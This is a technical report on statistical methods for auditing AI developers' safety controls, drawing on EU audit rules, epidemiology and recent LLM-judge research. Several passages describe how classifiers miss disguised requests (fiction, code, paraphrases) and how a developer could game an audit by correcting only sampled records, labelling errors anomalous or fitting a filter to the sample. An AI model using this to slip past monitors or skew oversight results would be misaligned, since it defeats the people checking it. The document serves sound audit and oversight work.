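The European Commission's *Guidance for Member States on the Annual Control Report and Audit Opinion* (2018) works through an example. Auditors check 100 out of 1,000 units of expenditure, find errors worth 2, and project an error rate of 2.2%. The national authorities set aside 50 units for further checks. The auditors estimate that 2.2% of the remaining 950, or 20.9, is in error. The authorities then correct the errors already found, worth 2, which leaves an estimated 18.9 in error out of 948. The residual rate is 1.99%, just under the ceiling of 2%.

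If the 50 units had not been set aside, the same calculation would give 20 out of 998, or 2.004%, and the programme would fail. The formula assumes that units removed from the population have the average error rate. The true rate among the remaining payments is probably lower than the formula gives if the authorities set aside doubtful payments, and it is higher if they set aside clean ones. An auditor of an AI developer should therefore find out why any records were removed from the population.

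In the million-request example, suppose the requests went through a batch service that holds answers for a day before releasing them, so the developer can still stop a bad one. If the developer withdraws only the 3 bad answers that the auditor happened to find, an estimated 977 errors remain among 979,997 records, and the error rate still rounds to 0.1%.

If the developer instead searches all the held answers, and finds and withdraws 400 of the missed violations, the estimate falls to 580 out of 979,600, or about 0.06%. The upper limit falls from 2,530 to 2,130 violations, or about 0.22%. The limit falls by a smaller proportion because the search did not reduce the uncertainty about the original number of violations.

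National authorities can also correct for errors they haven't found. If the residual rate is still above 2%, the European Commission expects them to make an *extrapolated correction*, which means deducting money from the accounts in proportion to the estimated error. If the estimated error were 3% of 1,000 units, they could reach 2% by deducting about 10.2 units, without knowing which payments were wrong. An AI developer has no equivalent, because it can't withdraw a forbidden answer without knowing which one it is.

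#### When a correction counts

Under the European Commission's rules, an error counts as corrected only if the authorities have deducted the amount from a payment claim or the accounts before the auditor finishes its report. Money still under assessment is excluded from the population but does not count as a correction. The auditor has to check that the corrections are final.

An auditor of an AI developer could use the same test and ask whether the error still had its effect. By that standard, withholding an answer before release corrects the error, and so does having staff revert an agent's harmful code change before anyone runs it. Suspending a user's account after they have read the answer does not correct the error, and neither does retraining the classifier, though retraining may reduce the errors in next month's log.

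The auditor also has to know whether a correction came before or after the sampling. If the developer withdrew the 400 answers first, they weren't in the set the auditor sampled from, so the estimate of 980 already excludes them. Subtracting them would count the same correction twice.

Staff may say that they already knew about an error in the sample and were about to fix it. The European Commission lets auditors leave such an error out of the projection only if documents show that the authorities had detected it and begun to act before the sample was drawn, and if they have since completed the correction. Otherwise the error counts in full. If the authorities corrected too little, the shortfall counts. An item that they withdraw after the draw stays in the sample, and the auditor may not replace it. Without these rules, an organisation could wait to see which records the auditor picked and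 then correct only those.

Auditors include irregular amounts below €250 in the error rate, even though authorities don't have to repay them, because they are evidence of how well the controls work. Auditors also may not offset overpayments with underpayments. The European Commission's *Updated Guidance for Member States on treatment of errors* (2015), written for an earlier funding period, had a section on netting errors off against an expenditure "buffer" within the same project, but the 2018 guidance ended the practice. By the same reasoning, a developer's refusals of harmless requests shouldn't offset its answers to forbidden ones.

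### Random, systemic and anomalous errors

The estimate of 980 treats all three violations in the sample as *random errors*, meaning that each represents others like it among the unread records. The European Commission treats errors as random by default but has separate rules for two other kinds.

A *systemic error* has a cause that affects other records in well-defined, similar circumstances. Under EU law, such errors result from a serious deficiency in the controls. If the authorities identify every payment that the cause could have affected, the auditor adds up the actual errors in those payments and projects only the remaining random errors. If the authorities haven't finished the search when the auditor reports, the auditor treats the systemic error as random and projects it as usual.

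An *anomalous error* is one that the auditor can show is not representative of the population. The auditor leaves it out of the projection and adds it to the total as a single item. If the authorities have already corrected the error, the auditor leaves it out of the total too and gives them no credit for the correction.

Suppose one of the three violations in the example came through a customer's custom build in which an engineer had misconfigured the classifier. Builds with the same fault handled 10,000 of the passed requests, and about 30 of those requests were in the sample. The estimate depends on how the auditor classifies that one violation.

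| Treatment of the third violation | Calculation | Estimated violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 3/3,000 × 980,000 | 980 |
| Systemic, and a search of all the faulty builds finds 250 violations | 2/2,970 × 970,000 + 250 | 903 |
| Systemic, but the search is incomplete | 3/3,000 × 980,000 | 980 |
| Anomalous and not corrected | 2/3,000 × 980,000 + 1 | 654 |
| Anomalous and already corrected | 2/3,000 × 980,000 | 653 |

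Calling a single violation anomalous reduces the estimate by a third, so a developer has good reason to argue for it. The European Commission accepts anomalous errors only in "extremely rare, well-motivated circumstances". The auditor must do extra work to establish with a high degree of certainty that the error is unrepresentative, and must describe that work in its report.

Labeling an error systemic can also make the estimate too low. In the example, the search found 250 violations in 10,000 requests, 25 times the rate in the whole sample, so the fault was clearly real. If it had found only ten, the rate would have been 0.1%, the same as in the whole sample, and the misconfigured builds would have been no worse than the rest of the log. The estimate would still have dropped to about 663, merely because the auditor looked for an explanation where it happened to find an error, and then replaced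 that error, which represented 327 others, with a count of ten.

The European Commission has a partial safeguard against this. If an error in the sample leads the auditor to further errors in the same project, the Commission calls the further errors *known errors*. The authorities must correct them, but the auditor still projects the original error, because nobody has checked whether other projects have the same problem. In an AI audit, further errors found by searching one customer's traffic would be known errors. For the fault to count as systemic, the developer would have to search every build that could share it. Its own staff could do the search, as national authorities do, but the auditor would have to review their work and confirm that it was good enough.

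### Coverage certificates

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari turn the elusion test into a set of *certificates*, which are statements with a guaranteed error probability at any sample size. Depending on where the auditor samples, a certificate puts an upper limit on the number or share of relevant items that the filter missed, or a lower limit on the filter's recall. They prove the guarantees and illustrate them with calculated examples, but they don't test them on a real audit. They also study document filters, not AI safety controls.

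In their main example, a filter flags 30,000 of 100,000 sentences for people to read. The auditor samples 300 of the other 70,000, finds none relevant, and can certify at 97.5% confidence that the filter missed at most 853 relevant sentences. One relevant sentence in the sample would have raised that limit to 1,287, and two to 1,668. The auditor also reads 500 of the flagged sentences and finds 100 relevant, which gives a lower limit of 4,983 relevant sentences among those flagged. From the two samples together, the auditor can certify at 95% confidence that recall is at least 85.3%.

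They also prove a limit on how much clever selection can reduce the number of requests an auditor must read. Suppose an auditor wants to show that fewer than 980 of the 980,000 requests a classifier passed were violations. A simple random sample with no violations would have to contain about 2,990 requests. With any other method that is just as reliable, and that succeeds at least 95% of the time when the classifier missed nothing, the auditor must still read at least 900 passed requests on average. This holds even if the auditor chooses each request based on the previous ones and also reads every blocked request.

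All the certificates depend on finalizing the filter, or a short list of candidate filters, before anyone looks at the auditor's labels. Suppose the developer in the million-request example sees the three violations in the sample and adds a rule that blocks only those three requests. If the auditor runs the new filter on the same sample, it will find no violations and calculate an upper limit of 0.1% instead of 0.26%. The filter has hardly improved, since about 977 of the estimated 980 missed violations would still get through.

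Developers are more likely to study the three violations and write a general rule to catch others like them. The rule may work very well, but the auditor can't measure how well using the sample that prompted it. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari note that even a bare pass or fail result reveals something about where a filter misses things. The developer can use the old labels to improve its classifier, as long as the auditor tests the new version on a fresh sample or planned for several rounds from the start, using a method designed for them.

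A developer can still use the audit to choose between several settings of a classifier if it lists them in advance. The auditor then divides the permitted chance of wrongly certifying a setting among them. To certify an error rate of at most 1% among the passed records, the auditor needs 299 error-free records if there is one setting, but 528 for each setting if there are ten. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recommend choosing the setting that flags the fewest records among those that meet the target. Otherwise, a useless classifier that blocks everything would rank best because it misses nothing.

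### Planting known cases

An auditor can also measure a control's miss rate directly by sending it requests known to be violations and counting how many it lets through. If the auditor sends 300 and the control lets 3 through, the miss rate is 1%, with an upper limit of about 2.6%.

When violations are rare, planting cases takes far fewer records than random sampling. To show by random sampling that the classifier in the example catches at least 99% of violations, the auditor would have to show that it missed no more than about 150 among the 980,000 passed requests. That would take a random sample of about 19,400 passed requests with no violations. The auditor could instead plant 299 violations, and the classifier would have to catch all of them.

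The miss rate measured on planted cases applies to real violations only if the planted cases resemble them. Suppose 90% of real violations are blunt requests and 10% are disguised, for instance as fiction or in code. If the classifier misses 1% of the blunt requests and 52% of the disguised ones, its overall miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 52%, or about 6%. An auditor who plants only blunt requests will measure about 1%. Planting more cases that are easier than real violations makes the estimate more precise, but it will still be too low. The estimate can also be too high if expert attackers write test cases that are harder than what ordinary users send.

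Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari require the known cases to be drawn independently from all real relevant items, and they rule out drawing them only from items the filter already picked. The equivalent mistake in an AI audit would be to test a classifier only on violations from its own block log, which it would catch again.

Auditors can validly obtain real cases by drawing a random sample from the whole log and keeping the violations. In the million-request example, a sample of 3,000 would contain about 48 violations. If the classifier had missed 3 of them, its estimated miss rate would be about 6%, with an upper limit of about 15%. The sample is unbiased, but it contains so few violations that the upper limit is far above the estimate.

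Planted cases are most useful alongside a sample of passed records, because the auditor can check one against the other. If the classifier missed only 1% of violations and caught 15,000, it missed about 150. A random sample of 3,000 passed requests would then contain three or more missed violations only about once in 80 audits. An auditor who found three would have good reason to suspect that the planted cases were too easy, but couldn't be sure. If the miss rate were 2.6%, the upper limit from the planted test, three or more would turn up about once in eight audits.

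Auditors can also plant altered copies of real violations, such as paraphrases or misspellings, to test whether a control is easy to evade. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also give a certificate for this test, but it covers only the kinds of alteration the auditor specified in advance, so a classifier that withstands one paraphrasing program may still fail against a person who tries other alterations.

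Known cases can also show how several controls work together. To find the combined miss rate of a classifier and the model's refusal training, the auditor multiplies the classifier's miss rate by the share that refusal training misses *among the violations that the classifier passed*. These violations may be harder than average, so multiplying the two controls' separate miss rates is right only if their failures are unrelated. If each control misses 10% of violations when tested separately, that method gives a combined rate of 1%. But suppose the auditor plants 300 cases, the classifier passes 30, and the model answers 15 of those. The combined miss rate is then 5%, with an upper limit of about 7.6%. Because only 30 cases reached refusal training, the auditor has learned little about how well it catches violations that the classifier misses.

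### Comparing the result with the tolerable rate

The European Commission compares the residual error rate, which is a best estimate, with its 2% ceiling. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari instead require the upper limit to be at or below the target. The Commission's example, with a residual rate of 1.99%, passes the first test but would almost certainly fail the second. Besides the error rate, national auditors have the results of their separate checks on how the paying authorities work. An auditor of an AI developer may have much less evidence, and so has more reason to use the upper limit.

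Suppose the auditor of the million requests had set a tolerable rate of 0.2%. The best estimate of 0.1% is below that rate, but the upper limit of 0.26% is above it. If auditors accepted any log whose best estimate was at or below 0.2%, they would allow up to 6 violations in a sample of 3,000. A developer whose true rate was 0.3%, or 1.5 times the tolerable rate, would then pass about one audit in five. If auditors instead required the upper limit to be at or below 0.2%, they would allow at most one violation, and the same developer would pass about one audit in 800. These figures assume that reviewers judge every record correctly. If reviewers overlooked some violations, the developer would pass more often under either rule.

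The stricter rule requires a larger sample. A developer with a true rate of 0.1% would pass only about 20% of the time with 3,000 records, but about 61% of the time with 6,000.

If the best estimate is above the tolerable rate, the auditor should conclude that the controls have failed the test. If only the upper limit is above it, as in the example, the result is inconclusive and the auditor can't report that the controls met the standard. The auditor can then draw a larger sample, using a method that accounts for having already tested the first one. Or, if the answers are still on hold, the developer can search for more of the missed violations. It would have to find and withdraw about 570 of them to bring the upper limit down to 0.2%.

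## Correcting for reviewers who misjudge records

The upper limits so far depend on the reviewer judging every record correctly. But even when everyone agrees on the standard, a reviewer can sometimes misapply it. Disagreement over what the standard means is a separate problem. A tired expert may skim past a disguised request for malware, or mistake a harmless security lesson for an attack. An AI model acting as the reviewer, called an *LLM judge*, makes both kinds of mistake too.

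Epidemiologists describe medical tests with two numbers that can also describe reviewers. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the reviewer flags a record that is an error. *Specificity* is the probability that the reviewer passes a record that is correct. A reviewer with 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity misses one error in five and wrongly flags one correct record in 200.

When errors are rare, most of a reviewer's flags can be false alarms. If a reviewer flags 80% of errors and 0.5% of clean records, then in 100,000 records with a true error rate of 0.1%, the reviewer will flag 80 of the 100 errors and about 500 of the 99,900 clean records. Only 14% of those flags are correct. At a true error rate of 10%, 95% of the reviewer's flags would be correct.

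### The Rogan–Gladen correction

The observed rate is a mixture of real errors that the reviewer caught and clean records that it flagged by mistake:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving this for the true rate gives the correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

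Suppose a reviewer flags 30 of 3,000 records, or 1.0%. With 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity, the corrected rate is 0.005 / 0.795, or about 0.63%. If specificity is only 99%, the corrected rate is zero, because a reviewer who wrongly flags one clean record in a hundred would flag 1.0% of the records in a log with no errors. Sensitivity matters much less here, since lowering it from 80% to 60% with specificity at 99.5% only raises the corrected rate from 0.63% to 0.84%.

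At a specificity of 98.5%, the formula gives a negative rate. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain that an impossible value means the assumed accuracy doesn't fit the observed rate. Chance can also produce one in a small sample. Some researchers replace negative results with zero, but an auditor who gets one should also recheck the specificity figure.

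The correction is established practice in epidemiology. Edwards and colleagues apply it to a survey in East Africa in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. An earlier study had estimated the test's sensitivity at 94.1% and its specificity at 96.9%. The corrected rate is 2.4%, less than half the observed rate.

### Uncertainty about the reviewer's accuracy

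The 2.4% has a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, so the survey can't rule out a rate of 0% or 8%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity figure, which was estimated from only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos (2020), in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies*, object that analysts often treat a test's accuracy as known when it is an estimate.

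The variance of the corrected rate has one term for each source of uncertainty:

variance = [*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *r*² · *Se*(1 − *Se*)/*m*₁ + (1 − *r*)² · *Sp*(1 − *Sp*)/*m*₀] / (*Se* + *Sp* − 1)²

Here *p* is the observed error rate among *n* records, and *r* is the corrected rate. The auditor measured the sensitivity, *Se*, on *m*₁ known errors and the specificity, *Sp*, on *m*₀ known clean records. When errors are rare, *r*² is very small, so the sensitivity term nearly vanishes but the specificity term remains.

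For the reviewer who flagged 30 of 3,000 records, the upper limit on the true rate is about 1.0% if its accuracy is known exactly. Suppose the auditor instead measured it, and found that the reviewer caught 80 of 100 known errors and wrongly flagged 2 of 400 clean records. The estimate is still 0.63%, but the upper limit rises to about 1.4%, and the result no longer rules out a rate of zero. (These limits use a normal approximation, which is rough with only two false alarms.)

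A sample with no flags also needs correcting, because the reviewer may have missed errors. The auditor can divide the upper limit on the error rate by the reviewer's sensitivity. If the reviewer flags none of 3,000 records, this correction raises the limit from 0.10% to 0.125% at 80% sensitivity, and to 0.5% at 20% sensitivity.

The auditor has to measure the reviewer's sensitivity separately, because a batch in which the reviewer flags nothing provides no evidence of it. *Catching One in Five* (2026) reports on an LLM judge that checked AI agents handling customer transactions. In one batch, the judge flagged nothing, but human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan–Gladen formula gives a defect rate of zero or less for that batch, whatever sensitivity the auditor enters.

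### Having an AI model read everything

An AI model can read every record in a log of a million, which no team of experts could do. Reading them all removes sampling error but leaves *labelling error*, the mistakes the model makes when it judges the records.

In the earlier example, a classifier passed 980,000 requests. Suppose 980 of them (0.1%) were violations, and an AI reviewer with 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity reads them all. It flags 784 violations and about 4,900 harmless requests, an observed rate of 0.58%. An auditor who applied the usual sampling formulas to this complete reading would report a rate almost six times too high, with a margin of error of zero.

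The Rogan–Gladen correction recovers the true rate of 0.1% only if the auditor knows the specificity precisely. An auditor who believed it was 99.45% would calculate a rate of 0.04%, and one who believed it was 99.55% would calculate 0.16%. Measuring specificity to within 0.05 percentage points would take about 76,000 records known to be clean.

A better approach is a *two-stage design*, in which the AI model labels every record and humans check a random subset. The auditor then combines the two:

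estimated rate = AI rate over all records + average of (human label − AI label) in the subset

where a label is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Suppose the AI reviewer flags 1.0% of the log. Among 3,000 randomly chosen records, it flags 36 (1.2%) and humans find 24 errors (0.8%). The AI rate was 0.4 points too high in the subset, so the estimate for the log is 1.0% − 0.4%, or 0.6%. Human labels alone would have given 0.8%. The adjustment is downward because the subset happened to contain more suspicious records than the log as a whole.

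Machine-learning researchers have called this *prediction-powered inference* (PPI) since 2023. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) shows that the basic formula is identical to the *difference estimator*, which survey statisticians published in 1976. Bad AI labels make the estimate less precise, but however bad they are, they don't bias it, because humans measure the AI model's average mistake on a random subset and subtract it.

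### When AI labels save human work

How much work the AI labels save depends on how often the AI model and the humans disagree. When errors are rare, the variance of an estimate from human labels alone is roughly the error rate divided by the number of records checked, while the variance of the difference estimator is roughly the disagreement rate divided by the same number. The AI labels therefore help only if disagreements are rarer than errors.

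A tuned version multiplies the AI labels by a factor λ, usually between 0 and 1, so that poor labels count for less. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains that a well-chosen λ ensures the estimate is at least as precise as one from human labels alone. The arithmetic below is for an AI reviewer with 80% sensitivity and 99.5% specificity that has labelled a very large log.

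| True error rate | Checks needed with human labels alone | With the difference estimator | With the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 270 | 265 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 700 | 510 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 5,200 | 890 |

When the true error rate is 0.1%, the AI reviewer's false alarms outnumber the real errors five to one. The plain difference estimator then needs five times as many human checks as an estimate that ignores the AI reviewer, and even the best-tuned version needs only 11% fewer checks than that estimate.

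In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked out when the Rogan–Gladen correction with AI labels is more precise than using the same human labels for a direct estimate. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85% even in the most favourable case, where half of the answers are wrong. By their formula, a judge with 99% sensitivity and specificity is worth using only if the error rate is above about 1%. They also tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two AI answers is better. None did better than human labels alone, though one judge did on an easier benchmark.

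In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the correction methods. They used about 400 to 500 Chatbot Arena votes for each of three pairs of models, kept the human labels for a random 10%, and repeated the split 1,000 times. The Rogan–Gladen correction gave 90% intervals 76 to 96 percentage points wide, which are nearly useless for a win rate, since it must lie between 0% and 100%. Tuned prediction-powered inference gave intervals of 27 to 30 points. However, the 41 to 49 human labels in each split would alone give an ordinary interval of about 23 to 26 points, so these weak judges don't seem to have reduced the human labelling needed.

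Both studies estimate rates near 50%. When errors are rare, the subset that humans label may contain none of the AI model's misses. At a true rate of 0.1% and a sensitivity of 80%, only one record in 5,000 is a missed error, and a random subset of 3,000 has a 55% chance of including none. The formula would then put the AI model's miss rate at zero, and the interval would be too narrow. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), which also uses model predictions to choose the records that humans label, reports intervals that failed to contain the true value far too often on a dataset of rare events. For very low rates, an auditor is safer sampling separately from the records the AI model flagged and those it passed, and computing an exact limit for each.

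An auditor who adjusts the AI model's instructions to fit the human labels needs fresh labels to measure the model's mistakes, just as a developer needs a fresh sample after changing its classifier. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that reusing the same labels makes the intervals too narrow.

### Borrowed accuracy figures

Human labels are expensive, so an auditor may want to reuse accuracy figures from last year's audit or from another developer. The difference estimator can't reuse them if the error rate has changed, because the AI model's average mistake changes with the error rate. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen correction still works, provided that the model is as good as before at recognising both errors and clean records.

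That condition can fail badly. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had LLM judges grade two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher. One judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Its sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 (0 for guessing, 1 for perfect judgement) was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

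The judge's raw grades put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan–Gladen correction with one shared set of accuracy figures increased this error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points. Prediction-powered inference, with separate human labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its interval did not include the true difference. An auditor comparing two developers with a shared correction could confidently rank them in the wrong order.

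### Selective auditing

Auditors can also use AI labels to choose which records humans read. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) considers an AI system that makes a stream of decisions, each with a confidence score. In the paper's simplest method, a human reviews every decision whose score is below a threshold and spot-checks each of the others with a small fixed probability. The threshold rises when a spot check finds an error, so that humans review more decisions, and falls slightly when a routine review finds one.

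The method controls the expected number of errors that no human reviewed, as a share of the expected total number of errors. If the target is 10%, this share will be close to 10% over a long enough stream. The guarantee needs no assumptions about how the decisions arise, and it holds even if the confidence scores are worthless, though humans then have to review more. The share can differ from the target by at most

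(1/η + 1/γ) / expected number of errors

where η sets how far the threshold moves after each error and γ is the spot-check probability. If both are 0.05, the difference is at most 1 percentage point for a stream with 4,000 errors. For a stream with 40 errors the bound is 100 points, which guarantees nothing.

Gibbs and colleagues offer a variant for rare errors that controls unreviewed errors as a share of all *decisions*. That share can be tiny even if humans reviewed none of the errors. A developer's claim that 99.9% of its answers were free of violations has the same weakness.

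They also assume that the human reviewer is always right. Suppose the reviewer recognises only 80% of the errors they are shown. The method can respond only to errors that the reviewer would recognise, so with a 10% target, humans catch 90% of that 80%, or 72% of all errors, and the other 28% get through.

In tests on two collections of harmful requests to AI models, GPT-5.4 labeled each answer eight times as a refusal or not, and the share of refusal labels served as the confidence score. On SORRY-Bench, with 7,040 answers, three versions of the method all came close to the target. On StrongREJECT, with 1,361 answers, two of them allowed slightly too many errors. Between 21% and 30% of the answers in these collections were harmful, so the results may not carry over to a log where one answer in a thousand is harmful.

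Selective auditing is more like a control that a developer could run than an estimate of the residual error rate. An outside auditor could still use the records it produces, because the developer knows how likely it was to select each decision for review.

### Checking the reviewers

All these corrections depend on how well the auditor measures the reviewer. In a *blind double review*, two people judge the same records without seeing each other's labels or the AI model's. If one flags 12 of the 15 errors the other found, the first person's sensitivity is about 80%. That figure is too high if both overlook the same subtle errors. An AI reviewer built on the same model as the audited system may be especially prone to this.

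In *adjudication*, a more experienced expert settles disagreements between reviewers. When errors are rare, the expert can also re-examine every flag. Suppose the expert confirms 15 of the 30 flags in the sample of 3,000. The rate of confirmed errors is 0.5%, and dividing by a sensitivity of 80% gives 0.63%, as before. But rechecking the 30 flagged records brings the upper limit down to about 0.96%, compared with 1.4% when specificity was measured on 400 clean records. Adjudicating the flags can't recover errors that nobody flagged, so the auditor still needs the sensitivity figure.

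A benchmark score is a poor substitute for measuring accuracy on the log itself. The judge that scored 0.09 on Gemma's biology answers scored 0.52 on Qwen's mathematics answers. Small changes to a judge's instructions also affect its judgments. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) describes a judge that saw a few worked examples before grading answers to questions about videos. When most of the examples were acceptances, the judge accepted far more answers than humans did, which inflated the measured accuracy by 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark. An auditor should measure the AI reviewer's accuracy with exactly the instructions it will use on the log.

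Random records are good for measuring specificity. To measure sensitivity, the auditor can plant known violations, unmarked, in the reviewers' queue, as it would to test a classifier. The labels on the reference records also need to come from people. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a model supplied the "ground truth" for 39 of 54 test items, so the agreement figures mostly measure how well one model matches another.

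Fiedler recommends that any report based on an LLM judge state whether the results are raw or corrected, how many human labels the correction used, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals. If those figures are poor, the auditor should make a weaker claim. The auditor also shouldn't pick whichever correction gives the most favourable result.

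## Relying on the work of a lower-layer auditor

An auditor of an AI developer is rarely the first to check the records. The developer's own staff may already have read a sample of the log, and a specialist firm may have spent weeks attacking the classifier. If the auditor accepts some of that work as evidence, it can read fewer records itself. Financial auditors do this routinely, under standards that govern when they may rely on others' work and what they must check first. Those standards were not written for AI developers, so applying them here is a proposal, and the figures in the worked examples are illustrative.

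### The layers at an AI developer

The checks at a large developer could form five layers.

| Layer | Typical work | Weakness as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Operating controls | Classifiers screen requests, and staff review alerts | Staff are judging their own work |
| Internal audit | A separate team tests whether the controls work and reports to the board | The developer employs the team |
| Specialist evaluators | Outside experts test for particular dangers, such as skill at cyberattacks | Narrow scope, and access on the developer's terms |
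| Lead external auditor | Draws its own sample, weighs the other evidence and gives an opinion | Limited time and access |
| Regulator | Reads the opinion and may investigate | Sees few records directly |

Besides METR, specialist evaluators already include Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Irregular, which tests their ability to carry out cyberattacks. Internal audit is less developed. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) found little evidence that anyone was checking developers' governance, organisational controls or compliance with their own safety frameworks. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to make someone responsible for this kind of assurance but lets them choose who.

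The main international rules are in the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board's *ISA 610 (Revised 2013), Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013). Under these rules, a company's internal checks count as an audit only if the team doing them is objective, competent and systematic. Otherwise they are treated as one more control, which the external auditor has to test. If a safety team attacks a model it helped to build, its checks would probably be treated as a control, however skilled the team is.

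### What the auditor must check first

The IAASB lets an external auditor use the work of a company's internal audit team only if the team's position in the company supports its objectivity, its members are competent, and it works systematically with quality control. Neither competence nor objectivity can make up for a lack of the other. If the team reports to management, the IAASB considers this a significant threat to its objectivity that the company would need other safeguards to reduce.

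If the internal audit team passes, the auditor reads its reports and checks that it planned, supervised and documented the work properly. The auditor must also repeat some of the work and make all the significant judgements itself. It must do more of the testing directly where the risk is higher or the testing takes more judgement. For the most serious risks, it may use internal audit only for procedures that involve limited judgement.

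These rules would restrict reliance on internal audit where an AI auditor has the most reading to do. Deciding whether an exchange gave real help with a cyberattack takes a lot of judgement, and the possible harm is severe, so the external auditor would have to judge most of the sampled exchanges itself. It could rely more on internal audit to match the log against billing records, or to check whether staff reviewed alerts on time.

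The American standard on internal auditors, AS 2605, likewise requires the external auditor to assess their competence and objectivity, according to a commentary by the IIA, the professional body for internal auditors. Other standards cover work by outside firms. ISA 600 deals with audits of corporate groups, where different auditors may check different subsidiaries. For audits involving several firms, the PCAOB's *AS 2101* requires the lead auditor to look into each of the other firms as part of determining whether they comply with independence and ethics rules.

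Under ISA 610, the external auditor has sole responsibility for its opinion, and using internal audit's work does not reduce that responsibility. If internal audit overlooked forbidden answers and the external auditor reached a wrong opinion by relying on internal audit's figures, the external auditor is still responsible for that opinion.

A firm can also rely on its own earlier work. IAASB warns that a firm hired to do a client's internal audit may later use the results in its external audit without examining them sceptically enough. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, raises a similar concern about evaluators who helped design the safety controls they later assess. She heads a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in stricter rules. She points out that the White House accord of September 2026 calls for outside assessors without defining who qualifies or what independence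 requires.

### How reliance reduces the sample

Auditors calculate how much testing they need with the *audit risk model*:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the error rate is above the tolerable rate and the auditor fails to notice. Inherent risk is the chance that the rate would be too high without controls, and control risk is the chance that the controls fail to bring it down. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own tests miss the problem. The auditor can't change inherent risk or control risk, but it can lower detection risk by reading more records.

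Suppose the target audit risk is 5%, the tolerable error rate is 1%, and the auditor plans for a sample with no errors. If the auditor gives no credit for earlier work, it sets the first two risks at 100%, so detection risk has to be 5%. If it credits a lower-layer auditor's work with halving the risk, detection risk can be 10%.

| Credit for earlier work | Detection risk allowed | Records to read | Audit risk if the credit was undeserved |
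|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 299 | 5% |
| Halves the risk | 10% | 230 | 10% |
| Quarters the risk | 20% | 161 | 20% |

If the lower-layer auditor's work was worthless and the log has an error rate of 1%, an auditor who checks the smallest of these samples, 161 records, has a one in five chance of finding no errors. Even if all 161 records are correct, the auditor can only conclude with 95% confidence that the log's error rate is at most 1.8%.

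An auditor that credits earlier work with cutting the risk to a quarter is treating that work as equivalent to 138 clean records it read itself. The auditor can check whether this is plausible. If a lower-layer auditor read 400 random records and found no errors, its work would justify that credit as long as it recognises at least 35% of errors, because 35% of 400 is 140. If the developer chose the records, or the lower-layer auditor was looking for a different kind of error, the work might justify no credit at all.

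Like a confidence level, an audit risk of 5% isn't the probability that a log that passed has too many errors. If 50 of 100 logs have too many errors and detection risk is 10%, 5 of those 50 pass, so audit risk is 5%. But even if all 50 good logs pass too, 5 of the 55 logs that pass, or 9%, have too many errors.

The ECA uses this model with inherent risk set at 0.6 or 1, and control risk at 0.15, 0.25 or 1, depending on how good the controls are. In the most favourable case, detection risk can be 0.05 / (0.6 × 0.15), or 56%, which is why its smallest samples need to provide only 45% confidence. Auditors must test any control they rely on, and must always test some payments directly, because managers can override controls and staff can collude.

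These values are judgements based on long experience of EU spending. Auditors of AI developers have little such experience, so they would find it hard to justify a control risk of 0.15. Multiplying the risks, like multiplying the miss rates of two controls, gives too low a result if the failures tend to occur together, for instance if the disguised requests that get past the classifier are also the ones the auditor finds hardest to recognise.

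### Re-performing some of the work

*Re-performance* means repeating a lower-layer auditor's checks to see whether the results hold. Suppose internal audit draws 400 records at random, finds 4 errors and reports an error rate of 1%. The external auditor then rechecks a random 80 of the 396 records that internal audit passed, without seeing internal audit's notes, and finds 2 errors.

The third-party auditor found two errors that internal audit had missed, in 2.5% of the records it rechecked. If the rate is the same in all 396 records that internal audit had passed, internal audit missed about 9.9 errors. Adding the 4 it found gives 13.9 errors in 400 records, which raises the estimated error rate from 1% to about 3.5%. Internal audit seems to have found only about 29% of the errors, though this estimate is very rough because it depends on just two missed errors.

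The upper limit rises even more, from 2.3% if the 4 errors in 400 records are taken at face value to about 11% if a cautious auditor allows for missed errors. The 11% combines two limits, each at 97.5% confidence, one for the share of records that internal audit would flag (2.5%) and one for the error rate among those it passes (8.7%). It is so high mainly because the external auditor rechecked only 80 records. If the external auditor had rechecked all 396 records that internal audit passed and found 10 errors, the estimate would still be 3.5%, but the upper limit would be 5.4%.

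Even if the external auditor had found no errors in the 80 records, the same method would give a limit of about 7%. Rechecking a few records can therefore expose a careless lower-layer auditor, but it can't prove that one is careful. The IAASB requires some re-performance but doesn't set an amount. An external auditor who relies heavily on internal audit after a short recheck is relying mostly on their own assessment of the internal audit team.

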